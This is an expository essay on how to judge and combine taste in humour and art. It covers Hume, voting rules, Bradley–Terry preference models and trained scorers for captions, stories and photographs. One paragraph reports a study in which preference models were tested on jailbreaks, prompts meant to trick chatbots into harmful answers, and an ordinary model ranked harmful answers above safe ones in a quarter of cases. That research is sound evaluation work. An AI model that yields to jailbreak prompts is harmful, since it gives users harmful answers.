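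Hume did not expect good critics to agree about everything, either. He allowed for blameless differences that come from temperament or from the customs of one's time and country, and suggested that a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. So good critics may not agree on which of two works is better when their merit is similar. Hume's example of a plain error is ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton, who are at opposite extremes of merit. Hönekopp's results suggest that agreement is easiest in such cases.

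### Objectivity as a matter of degree

The programmer and essayist Paul Graham (2021) defends a similar view in *Is There Such a Thing as Good Taste?*, without starting from critics. He argues that if there were no good taste, there would be no good art, and nobody could be good at making it. No painter could then be better than a randomly chosen eight-year-old. Graham thinks this is obviously false, and concludes that good taste exists.

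Graham argues that a painting can be good even though its goodness seems to lie in viewers' reactions, because a thing has a property to the extent that the things it acts on respond in the same way. People have a lot in common, so their responses to art are not random. Objectivity is therefore a matter of degree and depends on how much the audience shares. Graham compares art to a vaccine. Immunity develops separately in each person's body, and a vaccine may work for one person and not another, but one vaccine can still be more effective than another.

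Hönekopp's method can roughly measure this degree of objectivity. For the faces in the first experiment, shared taste made up about half of the stable variation. But no single figure holds for all faces or all jokes, because the shared part grows when the options differ widely in quality. Graham's own examples, such as Leonardo and a beginner, differ about as widely as possible. They refute the claim that nothing is better than anything else, but they don't show that there is a fact about which of two good captions is funnier. Graham accepts a limit of this kind, since he holds that works have a partial order but not a total one.

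Graham's argument is weaker when he says that a vote is not enough to measure how well art works, and that we should instead imagine the responses of people who know art deeply and can ignore distractions such as the artist's fame. Excluding fame is reasonable, because it is not part of the painting. But the vaccine comparison is no reason to count only trained viewers, since a vaccine has to work on ordinary immune systems. If a caption is meant to amuse the magazine's readers, it is effective to the extent that it amuses them, whether or not they know anything about cartoons. Graham needs Hume's argument, or something like it, to explain why trained responses should count for more.

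### Who preferred the AI captions

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues asked people to compare ten captions by Claude 3 Opus, then one of the strongest language models, with the ten best human captions for the same cartoon. Six crowd workers preferred the AI captions 35.4% of the time, and a former New Yorker editor preferred them 1.6% of the time. Much stronger models have since replaced Claude 3 Opus, so these figures are a poor guide to what AI can write now. But they show how much a result can depend on the judge. A developer who trusted the workers would think the model was much closer to matching the best human entrants than one who trusted the editor.

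The 35.4% may reflect noise more than a taste for AI captions. When the same kind of workers compared human captions, they preferred captions ranked around 1,000th to the top ten 42.5% of the time. The AI captions did worse against the top ten than these lower-ranked human captions, although the two experiments used different sets of contests. Repeating the comparisons with the same workers would have shown how much of the 35.4% was stable preference.

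The editor judged partly on style, explaining that the human captions were better phrased and more concise, "even independent from being funny". If the magazine wants captions that meet its editors' idea of good writing, 1.6% is the relevant figure, even if a crowd disagrees. The editor's verdict is only a prediction if the magazine wants to amuse its readers, and it can be checked against their votes. The editor predicted those votes very well for human captions, which is some reason to trust the editor over six workers. But readers never voted on the AI captions, and a preference for concise phrasing that predicts their votes on human captions might not predict their votes on AI ones.

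## Combining judges who disagree

When six crowd workers and a former editor disagree about a caption, a developer who needs one ranking has to combine their verdicts. How to combine them depends on the aim. If some captions really are funnier and each judge sees this imperfectly, the judges are like witnesses, and the aim is to work out which captions are funnier. If the judges simply have different tastes, they are more like voters, and the aim is a compromise between them.

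### Witnesses and voters

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published a result now called the *jury theorem*. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each judge independently gives the correct one with probability p. If p is above one half, a majority of the judges is right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 65% of the time on a panel of three, about 75% on a panel of 11, and about 98% on a panel of 101. With p = 0.4, the majority on a panel of 101 is right only 2% of the time.

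Independence matters as much as accuracy. If all 101 judges overrate short captions, they will make the same mistakes, and adding another hundred with the same bias won't correct them.

A developer can apply the theorem to captions by asking which of two captions most readers of the magazine prefer. A randomly chosen reader gives the correct answer whenever they belong to the majority, so p is above one half by definition. The theorem then implies only that a larger sample is more likely to show what most readers prefer. If Doerfler is right that some captions really are funnier than others, the theorem could also support using a larger sample to find the funnier one. But someone would first have to show that people detect funniness better than chance, and there is no list of correctly ranked captions to test them on.

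Without such a list, we cannot use accuracy to choose between rules for combining verdicts. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes two other standards from *social choice theory*, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision. One is whether a rule obeys the principles, or *axioms*, that any acceptable rule should obey. The other is how much benefit people could lose under the rule.

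### Three people and three jokes

The obvious rule is to let the majority decide each pair. Condorcet found that this can fail even when every judge has a perfectly consistent ranking:

| | Priya | Tom | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funniest | Pun | Story | Riddle |
| Second | Story | Riddle | Pun |
| Least funny | Riddle | Pun | Story |

Priya and Lena prefer the pun to the story, Priya and Tom prefer the story to the riddle, and Tom and Lena prefer the riddle to the pun. The majority's preferences form a *Condorcet cycle*, so no joke is a *Condorcet winner*, an option that a majority prefers to each of the others. If an editor runs a knockout, with two jokes in the first round and the winner facing the third, the joke that sits out the first round always wins.

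If three judges rank three jokes at random, their majority preferences form a cycle one time in 18 on average. Cycles are less likely when the judges share some of their taste, but more likely when there are more jokes to rank.

No set of scores can reproduce a cycle. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) work through a case with the same two-to-one majorities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each majority requires a gap in strength of ln 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps would add up to 2.08, but they must add up to zero because the cycle ends at the joke where it began. The model's best fit gives all three jokes equal strength and predicts an even split for every pair.

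### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Arrow's theorem, in its usual modern form, concerns rules that turn the judges' rankings into a group ranking, and asks for the following:

- The rule works for any rankings the judges might have.
- The result is itself a ranking, complete and without cycles.
- If every judge prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
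- Whether A or B comes higher depends only on how the judges rank those two. This is the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.
- There is no dictator, a judge whose preferences the group ranking follows whatever the others think.

With three or more options, no rule can do all of this. Majority voting on pairs does not always produce a ranking, because the majority's preferences can form a cycle. Some patterns of taste prevent this. For example, if jokes differ only in how rude they are, and each judge has an ideal level of rudeness and likes a joke less the further it is from that level, then an odd number of judges cannot produce a cycle. But jokes usually differ in more than one way, so cycles can still occur.

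Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility is to collect scores instead of rankings. Arrow's rules use only rankings, which don't show whether a judge finds the pun slightly or vastly funnier than the story. Averaging scores always produces a ranking, respects unanimity, has no dictator, and compares two jokes using only the scores of those two. But this assumes that one reader's 9 means the same as another's. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains if each person has their own cardinal scale and nobody can compare the scales. A judge can also exaggerate to help a favourite, giving it 10 and everything else 0. And if judges mark a joke down because a better one is on the same page, the ranking of two jokes can again depend on which others are shown.

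### Majority judgement

The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed a rule meant to reduce these costs, which they call *majority judgement*. Judges grade every option on a common scale, and the option with the highest median grade wins. If two options tie, one median grade is removed from each and the medians are compared again. Wine competitions suit the method because their judges already share a scale. Here are five invented judges scoring two wines out of 100:

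| Judge | Wine P | Wine Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 75 |
| 2 | 70 | 75 |
| 3 | 80 | 78 |
| 4 | 85 | 90 |
| 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Median | 80 | 78 |
| Average | 78 | 81.6 |

P wins on the median, though Q has the higher average. If judge 5 tries to help Q by raising its score to 100, Q's average rises by two points but its median stays at 78. The median also limits the effect of an erratic score, which is useful because Hodgson's judges often contradicted themselves. The median doesn't prevent all manipulation, because judge 5 could still make Q win by scoring P below 70.

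Critics, including the voting theorists Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, point to results that look perverse. In the table, P wins even though four of the five judges score Q higher. Balinski and Laraki can reply that the judges were asked how good each wine is, not which they prefer. A majority thinks P deserves at least 80, but no majority thinks Q does.

If two more judges each give P 72 and Q 71, P's median falls to 72 and Q's only to 75. Adding two judges who prefer P therefore makes Q win, which is harder to defend.

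### What a fitted score does with disagreement

Preference models for chatbots usually learn from comparisons rather than grades. Developers pool the votes of many people and use them to fit a single Bradley–Terry score for each option. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that these scores rank options by a voting rule called the *Borda count*, which counts how many rivals each option beats, summed over all voters.

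The proof assumes unlimited votes on pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a score for each option that can take any value. Write s_a for the strength of option a, and σ(s_a − s_c) for the chance the model gives a of beating c. At the best-fitting strengths, every option a satisfies

Σ_c σ(s_a − s_c) = Σ_c P(a beats c)

The left side is how often the model predicts a will win if it meets each option once, and the right side is how often a actually wins. If the prediction were too low, raising s_a would improve the fit. Both sums can include a's comparison with itself, counted as half a win.

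The right side is a's Borda count, apart from a constant. The left side depends on s_a through the function f(t) = Σ_c σ(t − s_c), which is the same for every option and rises with t. So the option with more wins must have the higher strength. This argument doesn't require the votes to follow the Bradley–Terry model, so it holds even when they form a cycle. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

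### Five people and three colours

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, show how odd the outcome can be. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Each colour gets two points for a first place and one for a second:

| | From the two | From the three | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 7 |
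| Blue | 0 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 6 |
| Green | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0 | 2 |

Red wins, although three of the five people put blue first. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes predicts that red beats blue about 58% of the time, but only 40% of the people prefer red to blue. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two, so including green changes the winner even though nobody ranks it first.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated 2,048 comparisons from this population and used them to train a small language model to name a favourite colour. After standard training, which rewards the model for answers with a high fitted score, its answer was almost always red. When they removed green from the options, its answer was almost always blue.

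People could disagree about whether red is the wrong answer. Nobody ranks red last, while two people rank blue last, so someone choosing a colour for a shared kitchen might well prefer red. But a developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model has made the same choice, perhaps without knowing it.

The rule also gives people a reason to lie. If the three who like blue pretend to prefer green to red, red's count drops to 4, green's rises to 5, and blue wins with 6.

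### When the fitted order changes

Borda count measures how often an option beats its rivals, so the ranking depends on which rivals the developer includes and how often. If the developer draws green more or less often than the other colours, red comes first only when green makes up more than a fifth of the draws. Drawing green more often helps red because red beats green unanimously, while blue beats green by only three to two.

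Even with more data, the ranking still depends on how often each response is sampled. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups of judges and three responses, two of which appear equally often. Raising the third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with infinitely many votes.

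Near copies have a similar effect. If a language model produces ten versions of one pun and one version of a story, each version of the pun counts as a separate rival. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it, so ten near copies share roughly the weight of one. The correction needs a measure of similarity, and its guarantee assumes that preferences change smoothly as the text changes. This assumption often fails for jokes, because changing one word can remove the double meaning that made a pun work.

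Many developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's verdict, which also changes the voting rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to those verdicts ranks options by the number of majority contests they win, which is the *Copeland rule*. Blue wins both of its contests, so it would now come first.

### How much benefit a rule can lose

Votes on pairs also capture little of how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but a minority needs the information badly. If every vote counts the same, the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

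Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss. They give each person a utility u between 0 and 1 for every option and assume that each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model, preferring x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. The *distortion* of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations.

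For example, suppose β is 10. One reader in ten loves joke A, with a utility of 1, and gets nothing from joke B. The other nine get nothing from A and 0.05 from B. Their preference is so weak that they choose B only 62% of the time, but B still wins with 56% of all votes. The average utility is 0.1 for A and 0.045 for B, so choosing B loses more than half of the average utility that A would give.

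The table gives the bounds that Gölz and colleagues prove. Bounds marked "about" omit terms that become negligible as β grows. Standard preference training fits one score to everyone's votes and trains a model to maximise it. *Nash learning* instead trains a model whose answers people prefer at least half the time to those of any rival model. Developers usually also limit how far the trained model can move from the original.

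| Method | Distortion with no limit on movement | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard preference training | At least about β, at most a multiple of β² | Grows at least exponentially in β, and can be unbounded |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

The unbounded case arises when the two options in a pair are not drawn independently. With β = 10, the last row means that every method will, for some population, achieve only about a fifth of the best possible average. This bound gets worse as people choose more consistently, because choosing inconsistently between two jokes shows a weak preference, and perfectly consistent choices remove that evidence.

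These are worst cases, and nothing suggests that ordinary votes on captions come close to them. The calculation also adds up different people's utilities, so it relies on comparing them between people, as averaging scores does. Someone who rejects that comparison has no reason to accept distortion as a measure of loss.

### Choosing by lottery

A rule can also respond to a cycle by giving each option a probability instead of picking one winner. A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities that no other lottery beats, which means that if one joke is drawn from it and one from any other lottery, on average at least as many people prefer the first joke as prefer the second. For Priya, Tom and Lena, each joke gets a probability of one third. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets a probability of one, so blue would win among the five people above. Without the limit on movement, Nash learning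 produces a maximal lottery.

The probabilities in a maximal lottery can be surprising when the majorities differ in size. Suppose the pun beats the story by 80% to 20%, the story beats the riddle by 60% to 40%, and the riddle beats the pun by 60% to 40%. The maximal lottery picks the riddle 60% of the time and the other two 20% each. The pun has the best overall record and would win under Borda count, but a lottery that picked the pun often would lose to the riddle.

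Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies Arrow's conditions when those conditions are adapted to lotteries. In their experiment, a model trained with a method from this family almost always chose blue, whether or not green was an option. When the majority preferences formed a cycle, it named each colour about a third of the time, while a model given standard training arbitrarily settled on one colour.

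A lottery suits a chatbot that tells thousands of jokes better than a magazine that awards one prize, because the losing finalists could fairly complain that chance decided the result. It also doesn't help minorities when there is no cycle. If 51% of judges prefer one of two jokes, that joke gets all the probability. In the example with jokes A and B, a maximal lottery always picks B, as Borda count does.

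### Scores that keep their promises

In practice, a preference model has to score jokes that nobody has voted on, so it can't set each joke's score independently. It computes scores from features of the text, and can therefore rank one joke above another even when every judge preferred the second. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved this for scores that are weighted sums of features. The same weights apply to every comparison, so weights that fit most comparisons may give the wrong order for a pair on which everyone agreed.

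Ge and colleagues also found a rule that respects both unanimity and majority winners. More recently, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, try to repair the usual method instead of replacing it. They concentrate on two requirements. If everyone prefers one option to another, it should score higher, and if the majority's preferences form an order that the model can express, the scores should reproduce that order. As Dong and colleagues summarise the result, suitable weights on the comparisons in the Bradley–Terry fit can enforce both. Developers could therefore keep most of their existing training method. But neither requirement covers cases where the majority's preferences form a cycle.

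Dong and colleagues found that a more detailed description of the options loses less information but can expose more cycles, which no single score can fit. If a model can't tell two jokes apart, it averages over any disagreement about them. In tests on Jester, a collection of joke ratings, and on people's rankings of sushi, more detail reduced the error from lost information but increased the error from cycles. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

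### The joke that offends nobody

All these rules still produce one answer for everyone, even if some of them randomise it. For humour, there is a case against having a single answer. Halpern and colleagues, citing Balinski and Laraki, report a classic criticism that Borda count favours bland options over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with summaries. A third of readers strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average utility, but medium ones have the highest Borda count. In their example, the medium summary beats each of the others with only about 50.3% of the votes. A model trained hard enough on the fitted score could still write medium summaries for everyone.

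The criticism needs qualifying, because Borda count doesn't penalise a joke just for dividing the audience. Among three jokes, one that half the audience ranks first and half ranks last gets the same score as one that everybody ranks second. But if slightly more people rank the divisive joke last than first, the inoffensive one wins, however much the divisive joke's fans love it. A comedian may reasonably prefer a joke that 40% of a club will repeat to their friends over one that everyone finds pleasant.

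*The Parallax View* (Veale, 2026) selects for jokes that divide two simulated judges. GPT-4.1 writes jokes about a topic in batches of ten, then predicts, in two separate prompts, how offensive each joke would be to an ardent fan of the topic and to a fierce critic, on a scale from 0 to 100. The program keeps a joke if the fan's predicted offence exceeds the critic's by at least 20 points. If a topic yields too few such jokes, the threshold drops by 10% with each new batch. For a set-up calling a trip to IKEA a great family activity, the punchline "If you want to watch your parents get divorced" had a gap of 23 points, while one about leaving with new enemies had a gap of 8.

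Veale uses offence because language models overrate how funny jokes are, including their own, and should be better at predicting offence, which their developers train them to avoid. The program generated 2,658 jokes on 100 topics and kept 1,000. Jokes about Donald Trump and Elon Musk easily produced large gaps, while string theory had the lowest share of jokes kept, at 10%. Veale also published 5,000 pairs of jokes that share a set-up, with one punchline above the threshold and one below it.

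However, Veale says the central hypothesis has not yet been validated, and no human audience has tested it. The gap measures predicted offence rather than laughter, so a plain insult to a singer could score as well as a good joke about the singer's fans. Incoherent jokes tend to get small gaps, which filters out some failures. But both imagined audiences come from one model, and real fans often enjoy jokes about what they love. A fair test would show the 5,000 pairs to actual fans and critics and check whether the punchline with the larger gap gets more laughs, and from which group.

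Siththaranjan and colleagues treat disagreement as a safety warning, whereas Veale treats it as a selling point. Their method predicts a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. They trained it on comparisons in which some judges had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which was which. They then tested it on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary preference model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of the jailbreaks. One version of their method cut this to 13% when they judged each answer by the bottom of its range. The votes alone can't settle whether a wide range of reactions should count for or against an option.

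### A ranking for each audience

Developers can also keep the rankings separate. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that sort judges into groups and fit a score to each group. They also describe a form of personalised prediction that learns a score for each user by combining a few shared components. Among the five people choosing colours, separate rankings would give two people red and three blue, so everyone would get their first choice.

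Grouping people by background only partly solves the problem, because members of the same group also disagree, as Hönekopp's judges did about faces. Grouping them by their votes may work better, but we can't tell from one vote per person whether a population is indifferent between two jokes or split between passionate supporters of each. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these cases apart if preferences are structured in certain ways.

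Personal rankings also have a drawback, since people who only get what they already like have less chance to acquire new tastes. They also don't help when everyone hears or reads the same joke. A chatbot can tell each user a different one, but a magazine prints one winning caption, and a speaker at a wedding has one audience. The editor or speaker still has to weigh one group's delight against another's annoyance. Separate rankings would at least show an editor that blue is the first choice of three people and the last choice of two, which the totals of 7 and 6 don't show.

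## Training models to predict human judgement

A program that writes a joke on request needs a score for it immediately, but voting rules only rank options that people have already voted on. Developers therefore get the score from a preference model, which they train on people's past judgements.

### From upvotes to a score

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict human judgements of short stories, using upvotes from r/WritingPrompts as the judgements. They dropped stories that had fewer than 10 upvotes or were very short or very long, then paired stories written to the same prompt. They kept a pair only if the upvotes differed by at least 25% and the story with more upvotes was the newer one, since older stories have had longer to collect votes. The longer story had more upvotes in 65% of these pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories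 won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training.

The scorer is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number r for each story. Training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −ln σ(r_winner − r_loser)

where σ(r_winner − r_loser) is the winner's chance under the Bradley–Terry model. If both stories get the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the winner leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 if the winner trails by 2.

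The test used 2,480 pairs of stories posted from 2023 onwards, all newer than the training stories. The best scorers ranked 78% of the pairs correctly, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the untrained model judges.

Fein and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked readers to compare the stories that the scorer ranked first and last. Readers chose the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41%. This is a modest gap between first and last out of 64, although stories by the same AI models probably differ less in quality than stories by different people on a forum.

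### What the filters build in

The choice of judges determines what the score means. Fein and colleagues note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, so their scorer reflects what that group likes. *StoryAlign* (2026) gets about 100,000 training pairs from readers of Chinese and English literary sites, while *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) tests a story scorer on 500 pairs judged by professional screenwriters. A scorer could predict the preferences of one of these groups well and those of another badly.

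Fein and colleagues also tested their corrections for time and length. Without the time rule, a small scorer levelled off at 65% accuracy. Without the length correction, it levelled off at 70% and strongly favoured longer stories. Both of these training sets had far more pairs than the filtered one. But the test pairs had passed through the same filters, which gave the filtered training set an advantage. Balancing the lengths also removes from the data any real preference readers may have for longer stories.

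Discarding close pairs changes what an accuracy figure means even more. It makes sense to discard a pair with 10 and 11 upvotes, because the difference is mostly chance. But a vote can also be close because many people voted and disagreed. For the three pairs of captions that split 60/40, 75/25 and 90/10, the accuracy ceiling on single votes was 75%. If the developer drops the closest pair, the ceiling rises to 82.5%, even though the predictor and the voters are the same.

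The filter also hides disagreement from the model. Each remaining pair has one winner, so a pair that split the crowd 75/25 gives the same training signal as one that split it 90/10. Searching for the best caption eventually requires choosing between good captions with similar ratings, and the filter removed those pairs.

### Captions

Results on caption ranking are easy to misread because papers use different tests. In the test by Hessel and colleagues, the model gets a cartoon and two captions and picks the better one. *Anamnesis* (2026) uses this test to evaluate simulated survey respondents. It gives an example in which the correct answer is "If we time it right, I can get you in this house today" and the other caption is "It comes with sub-par schools but a world-class trauma center."

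Zhou and colleagues use two other tests, based on the crowd's ranking. The easy test compares the top ten entries with those ranked 1,000–1,009, the same ranks used for the crowd workers' pairs. The hard test compares ranks 30–39 with ranks 300–309. In a contest with 6,000 entries, all of these are in roughly the top 5%.

The researchers started from an accuracy of about 67%, which earlier studies had reported for models such as GPT-4. They first improved the written descriptions that stood in for the cartoons. GPT-4o had made mistakes in 89 of the 379 descriptions, in one case turning two snakes into a turtle and a snake. They then had o1-preview explain why each caption was funny, including the weak ones. They trained GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 cartoons, using the crowd's ranking as the correct answer, and tested it on 100 other cartoons.

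Training on the crowd's preferences produced most of the improvement. GPT-4o scored 67.3% on the easy test with prompting alone, 79.4% after training without the explanations, and 82.4% after training with them. The better descriptions added only about one point to the final figure.

They also prompted models to answer as a particular kind of person. The best of nine personas, a female lawyer, raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.5% to 76.5% on 200 pairs, a gain of six correct answers that could easily be luck. A Bob Mankoff persona made no difference. In the main comparison, which, judging by its margins of error, used about 1,000 pairs, GPT-4o got only 67.3% even with its best persona, worked examples and explanations.

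Five human experts averaged 78% on pairs like those in the easy test and 61.6% on pairs like those in the hard one. The trained model roughly matched them, scoring 82.4% and 63.2%. The real Mankoff and the experts' majority vote did slightly better than the model on both kinds of pair. The figure of about 90% mentioned earlier comes from the paper's text and does not match these results. Each expert judged only 50 pairs of each kind and, like the crowd workers, was not asked to predict votes.

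Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, built incongruity theory into the training. They started with Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that accepts images, and trained it first on discussions and guides about caption writing, then on worked analyses that describe the cartoon, identify what is out of place and check whether each caption makes sense of it. In the last stage, they rewarded the model for picking the right caption. When it picked correctly, it could get a larger reward for an analysis that mentioned important details of the drawing and followed captionists' advice on style.

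| Model | Tested by | Hessel and colleagues' test | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompting only | Zhou and colleagues | – | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o, trained, with explanations | Zhou and colleagues | – | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| o3, prompting only | Vural and colleagues | 62.9% | 69.1% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B, prompting only | Vural and colleagues | 55.6% | 53.7% | 50.3% |
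| Qwen2.5-VL 72B, trained on incongruity | Vural and colleagues | 76.1% | 62.6% | 50.9% |

The 76.1% and 82.4% scores come from different tests, so they don't show which model is better. Vural and colleagues' model got 62.6% on the easy test and did no better than guessing on the hard one. Zhou and colleagues' model had the advantages on these tests of having trained on pairs from the same ranks and working from improved descriptions instead of the drawings.

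With a smaller version of the model, the reward stage alone raised accuracy on Hessel and colleagues' test from 55.1% to 59.0%, and all the stages together raised it to 64.4%. This is some evidence that incongruity theory is useful for training.

Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026), in *Cards Against LLMs*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, without training them. The models played Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest card. Given ten cards, they chose the same one as a human player in 13–18% of nearly 5,000 rounds. Random guessing would match the human's choice 10% of the time, and choosing the most popular card would match it 19% of the time.

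Each round records only one player's choice, so the data don't show how often two players would agree, and 18% may be closer to the best possible score than it looks. But the models also had biases that people don't share. Pairs of models agreed in 21–45% of rounds, and four of the five models chose cards with bodily humour in 31–40% of rounds, compared with 21% for people. DeepSeek's model also favoured whichever card came third in the list. Newer models have replaced most of these models, so the percentages may be out of date.

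### Moving to another audience

A model that predicts one crowd's judgements well may fail with another crowd. Tikhonov and Ivanov measured this while building a system for SemEval-2026, a set of competitions in language processing. The one they entered asked programs to write jokes about a headline or containing given words, and people compared the results. Their system generates 50 candidate jokes for each task and uses a preference model to choose one.

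To train the preference model, researchers collected 2,543 comparisons of AI-written one-liners on a website called Humor Arena. Visitors could also answer that both jokes were good or both were bad, but the researchers excluded those answers from training. A language model listed the differences between the jokes in each pair, and the researchers grouped these into 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and a clear punchline. For a new pair, a language model marks which joke shows more of each feature, and a regression combines the marks to predict which joke people will prefer.

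They trained the same kind of model on two other collections, one based on Reddit votes and one on comparisons by paid assessors, and tested each model on all three:

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on paid assessors | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Paid assessors | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The Reddit model was the most accurate on its own data and barely better than guessing elsewhere. The paid assessors' model did better on Reddit than on its own kind of data, which suggests that the Reddit pairs were easier to predict. Accuracy on a new collection therefore depends on both how consistent its verdicts are and how similar the audiences' tastes are. The jokes also differ between collections, so the table does not isolate differences between audiences.

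The system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish, using the same 17 features for all three languages. The result is encouraging, but it also depends on how good the candidates were, so it doesn't show how much the preference model contributed.

### Correct for whom?

Developers usually train models that judge photographs to predict the average score first and then adapt them to individual users, as Chen, Strafforello and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches*. In *Correct for Whom?*, Goree, Khoo and Crandall compare this approach to Kant's view that people would agree about beauty if they set aside their personal interests. In this comparison, the average is the neutral judgement, and individual departures from it should have identifiable causes. Feminist critics of Kant reply that supposedly neutral standards reflect the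 people who set them. Goree argues in *When Algorithms Approach Subjective Problems, Who Are They Correct For?* that even an average of many people's views is not neutral.

If the critics are right, average scores should predict some people's choices much better than others'. To test this, Goree and colleagues took photographs with published average scores and asked 165 people which photograph in each pair they enjoyed more. Participants could also say that they enjoyed both or neither, or that the pictures were too different to compare. Each person judged 20 pairs that everyone saw and 80 that nobody else saw.

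The published scores predicted 42.7% of answers on average, compared with about a third for guessing. Individual participants ranged from 29% to 58%. Goree and colleagues conclude that the scores represent some people's tastes much better than others'. But each participant's figure comes from only 80 pairs. Even if the scores were equally accurate for everyone, chance alone would spread the results of 165 people from about 28% to 57%.

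The results for personalisation are harder to explain by chance. Goree and colleagues adapted an existing model to each participant using the 20 shared pairs. Its average accuracy on the other 80 pairs hardly changed, but the standard deviation between people nearly doubled, from 6.5 to 12.9 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 5.5 points. Personalisation therefore seems to have made the model more accurate for some people and less accurate for others.

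The researchers could not predict whose choices would match the published scores. Age, gender, race, education, language and features of the pictures together explained only 2.3% of the mismatches. But if much of the variation between people was due to chance, demographics could not have explained much of it.

Twenty pairs may also be too few to learn someone's taste. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) had 30 people each rate 300 photographs from 1 to 5. An AI interviewer asked about their preferences, and a language model used the answers to propose features that might explain their ratings. The system combined these features with an image model trained on the same person's ratings. On 45 unseen photographs, its average error was 0.549 points, compared with 0.561 for the image model alone. The improvement was larger,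 averaging 21%, for photographs the person had rated 5.

When participants rated the test photographs again at least two weeks later, their new ratings differed from the old ones by more than the system's predictions did. Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than that person's future self. But the comparison favours the system. If someone's ratings vary randomly around a stable preference, two ratings will typically differ from each other by about 1.4 times as much as either differs from that preference. A good model estimates the preference itself, so its predictions can be closer to the first ratings than the second ratings are.

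Other participants made the worst predictions, even after seeing 255 of the person's ratings and a summary of the interview. They tended to err towards their own tastes.

These participants had each supplied hundreds of ratings, which few users of a real product would do. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) provides a more realistic test, using only 5 to 15 rated images from each of 27 people who were not in the training data.

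### Keeping the disagreement

A model can also predict how much people will disagree. *Modeling, Quantifying, and Predicting Subjectivity of Image Aesthetics* (2022) shows two pictures with almost the same average score, about 5.92, but much more disagreement about one of them. A model that predicts only averages cannot capture this difference. The paper therefore trains networks to predict the amount of disagreement and uses these predictions to recommend images.

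Pairwise comparisons contain some of this information too. One version of the method by Siththaranjan and colleagues gives each option an average score μ and a spread σ. The predicted chance that A beats B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. This is Thurstone's law with r set to zero and a separate σ for each option. If A leads by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, A should win 92% of the time. If both spreads are 2, A should win only 64%.

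The method also estimates how much of the variation in scores the text itself explains. The figure was 0.89 for the chatbot comparisons based on helpfulness, 0.77 for those based on harmlessness and 0.53 for the unlabelled mixture of the two. Developers can therefore treat a low figure as a sign that the judges were applying different standards.

However, the formula treats the two scores as independent. Suppose half the readers love puns and half hate them, but all agree on which of two puns is better. Each pun's score should have a wide spread, so the formula would predict a close vote even though the real vote would be unanimous.

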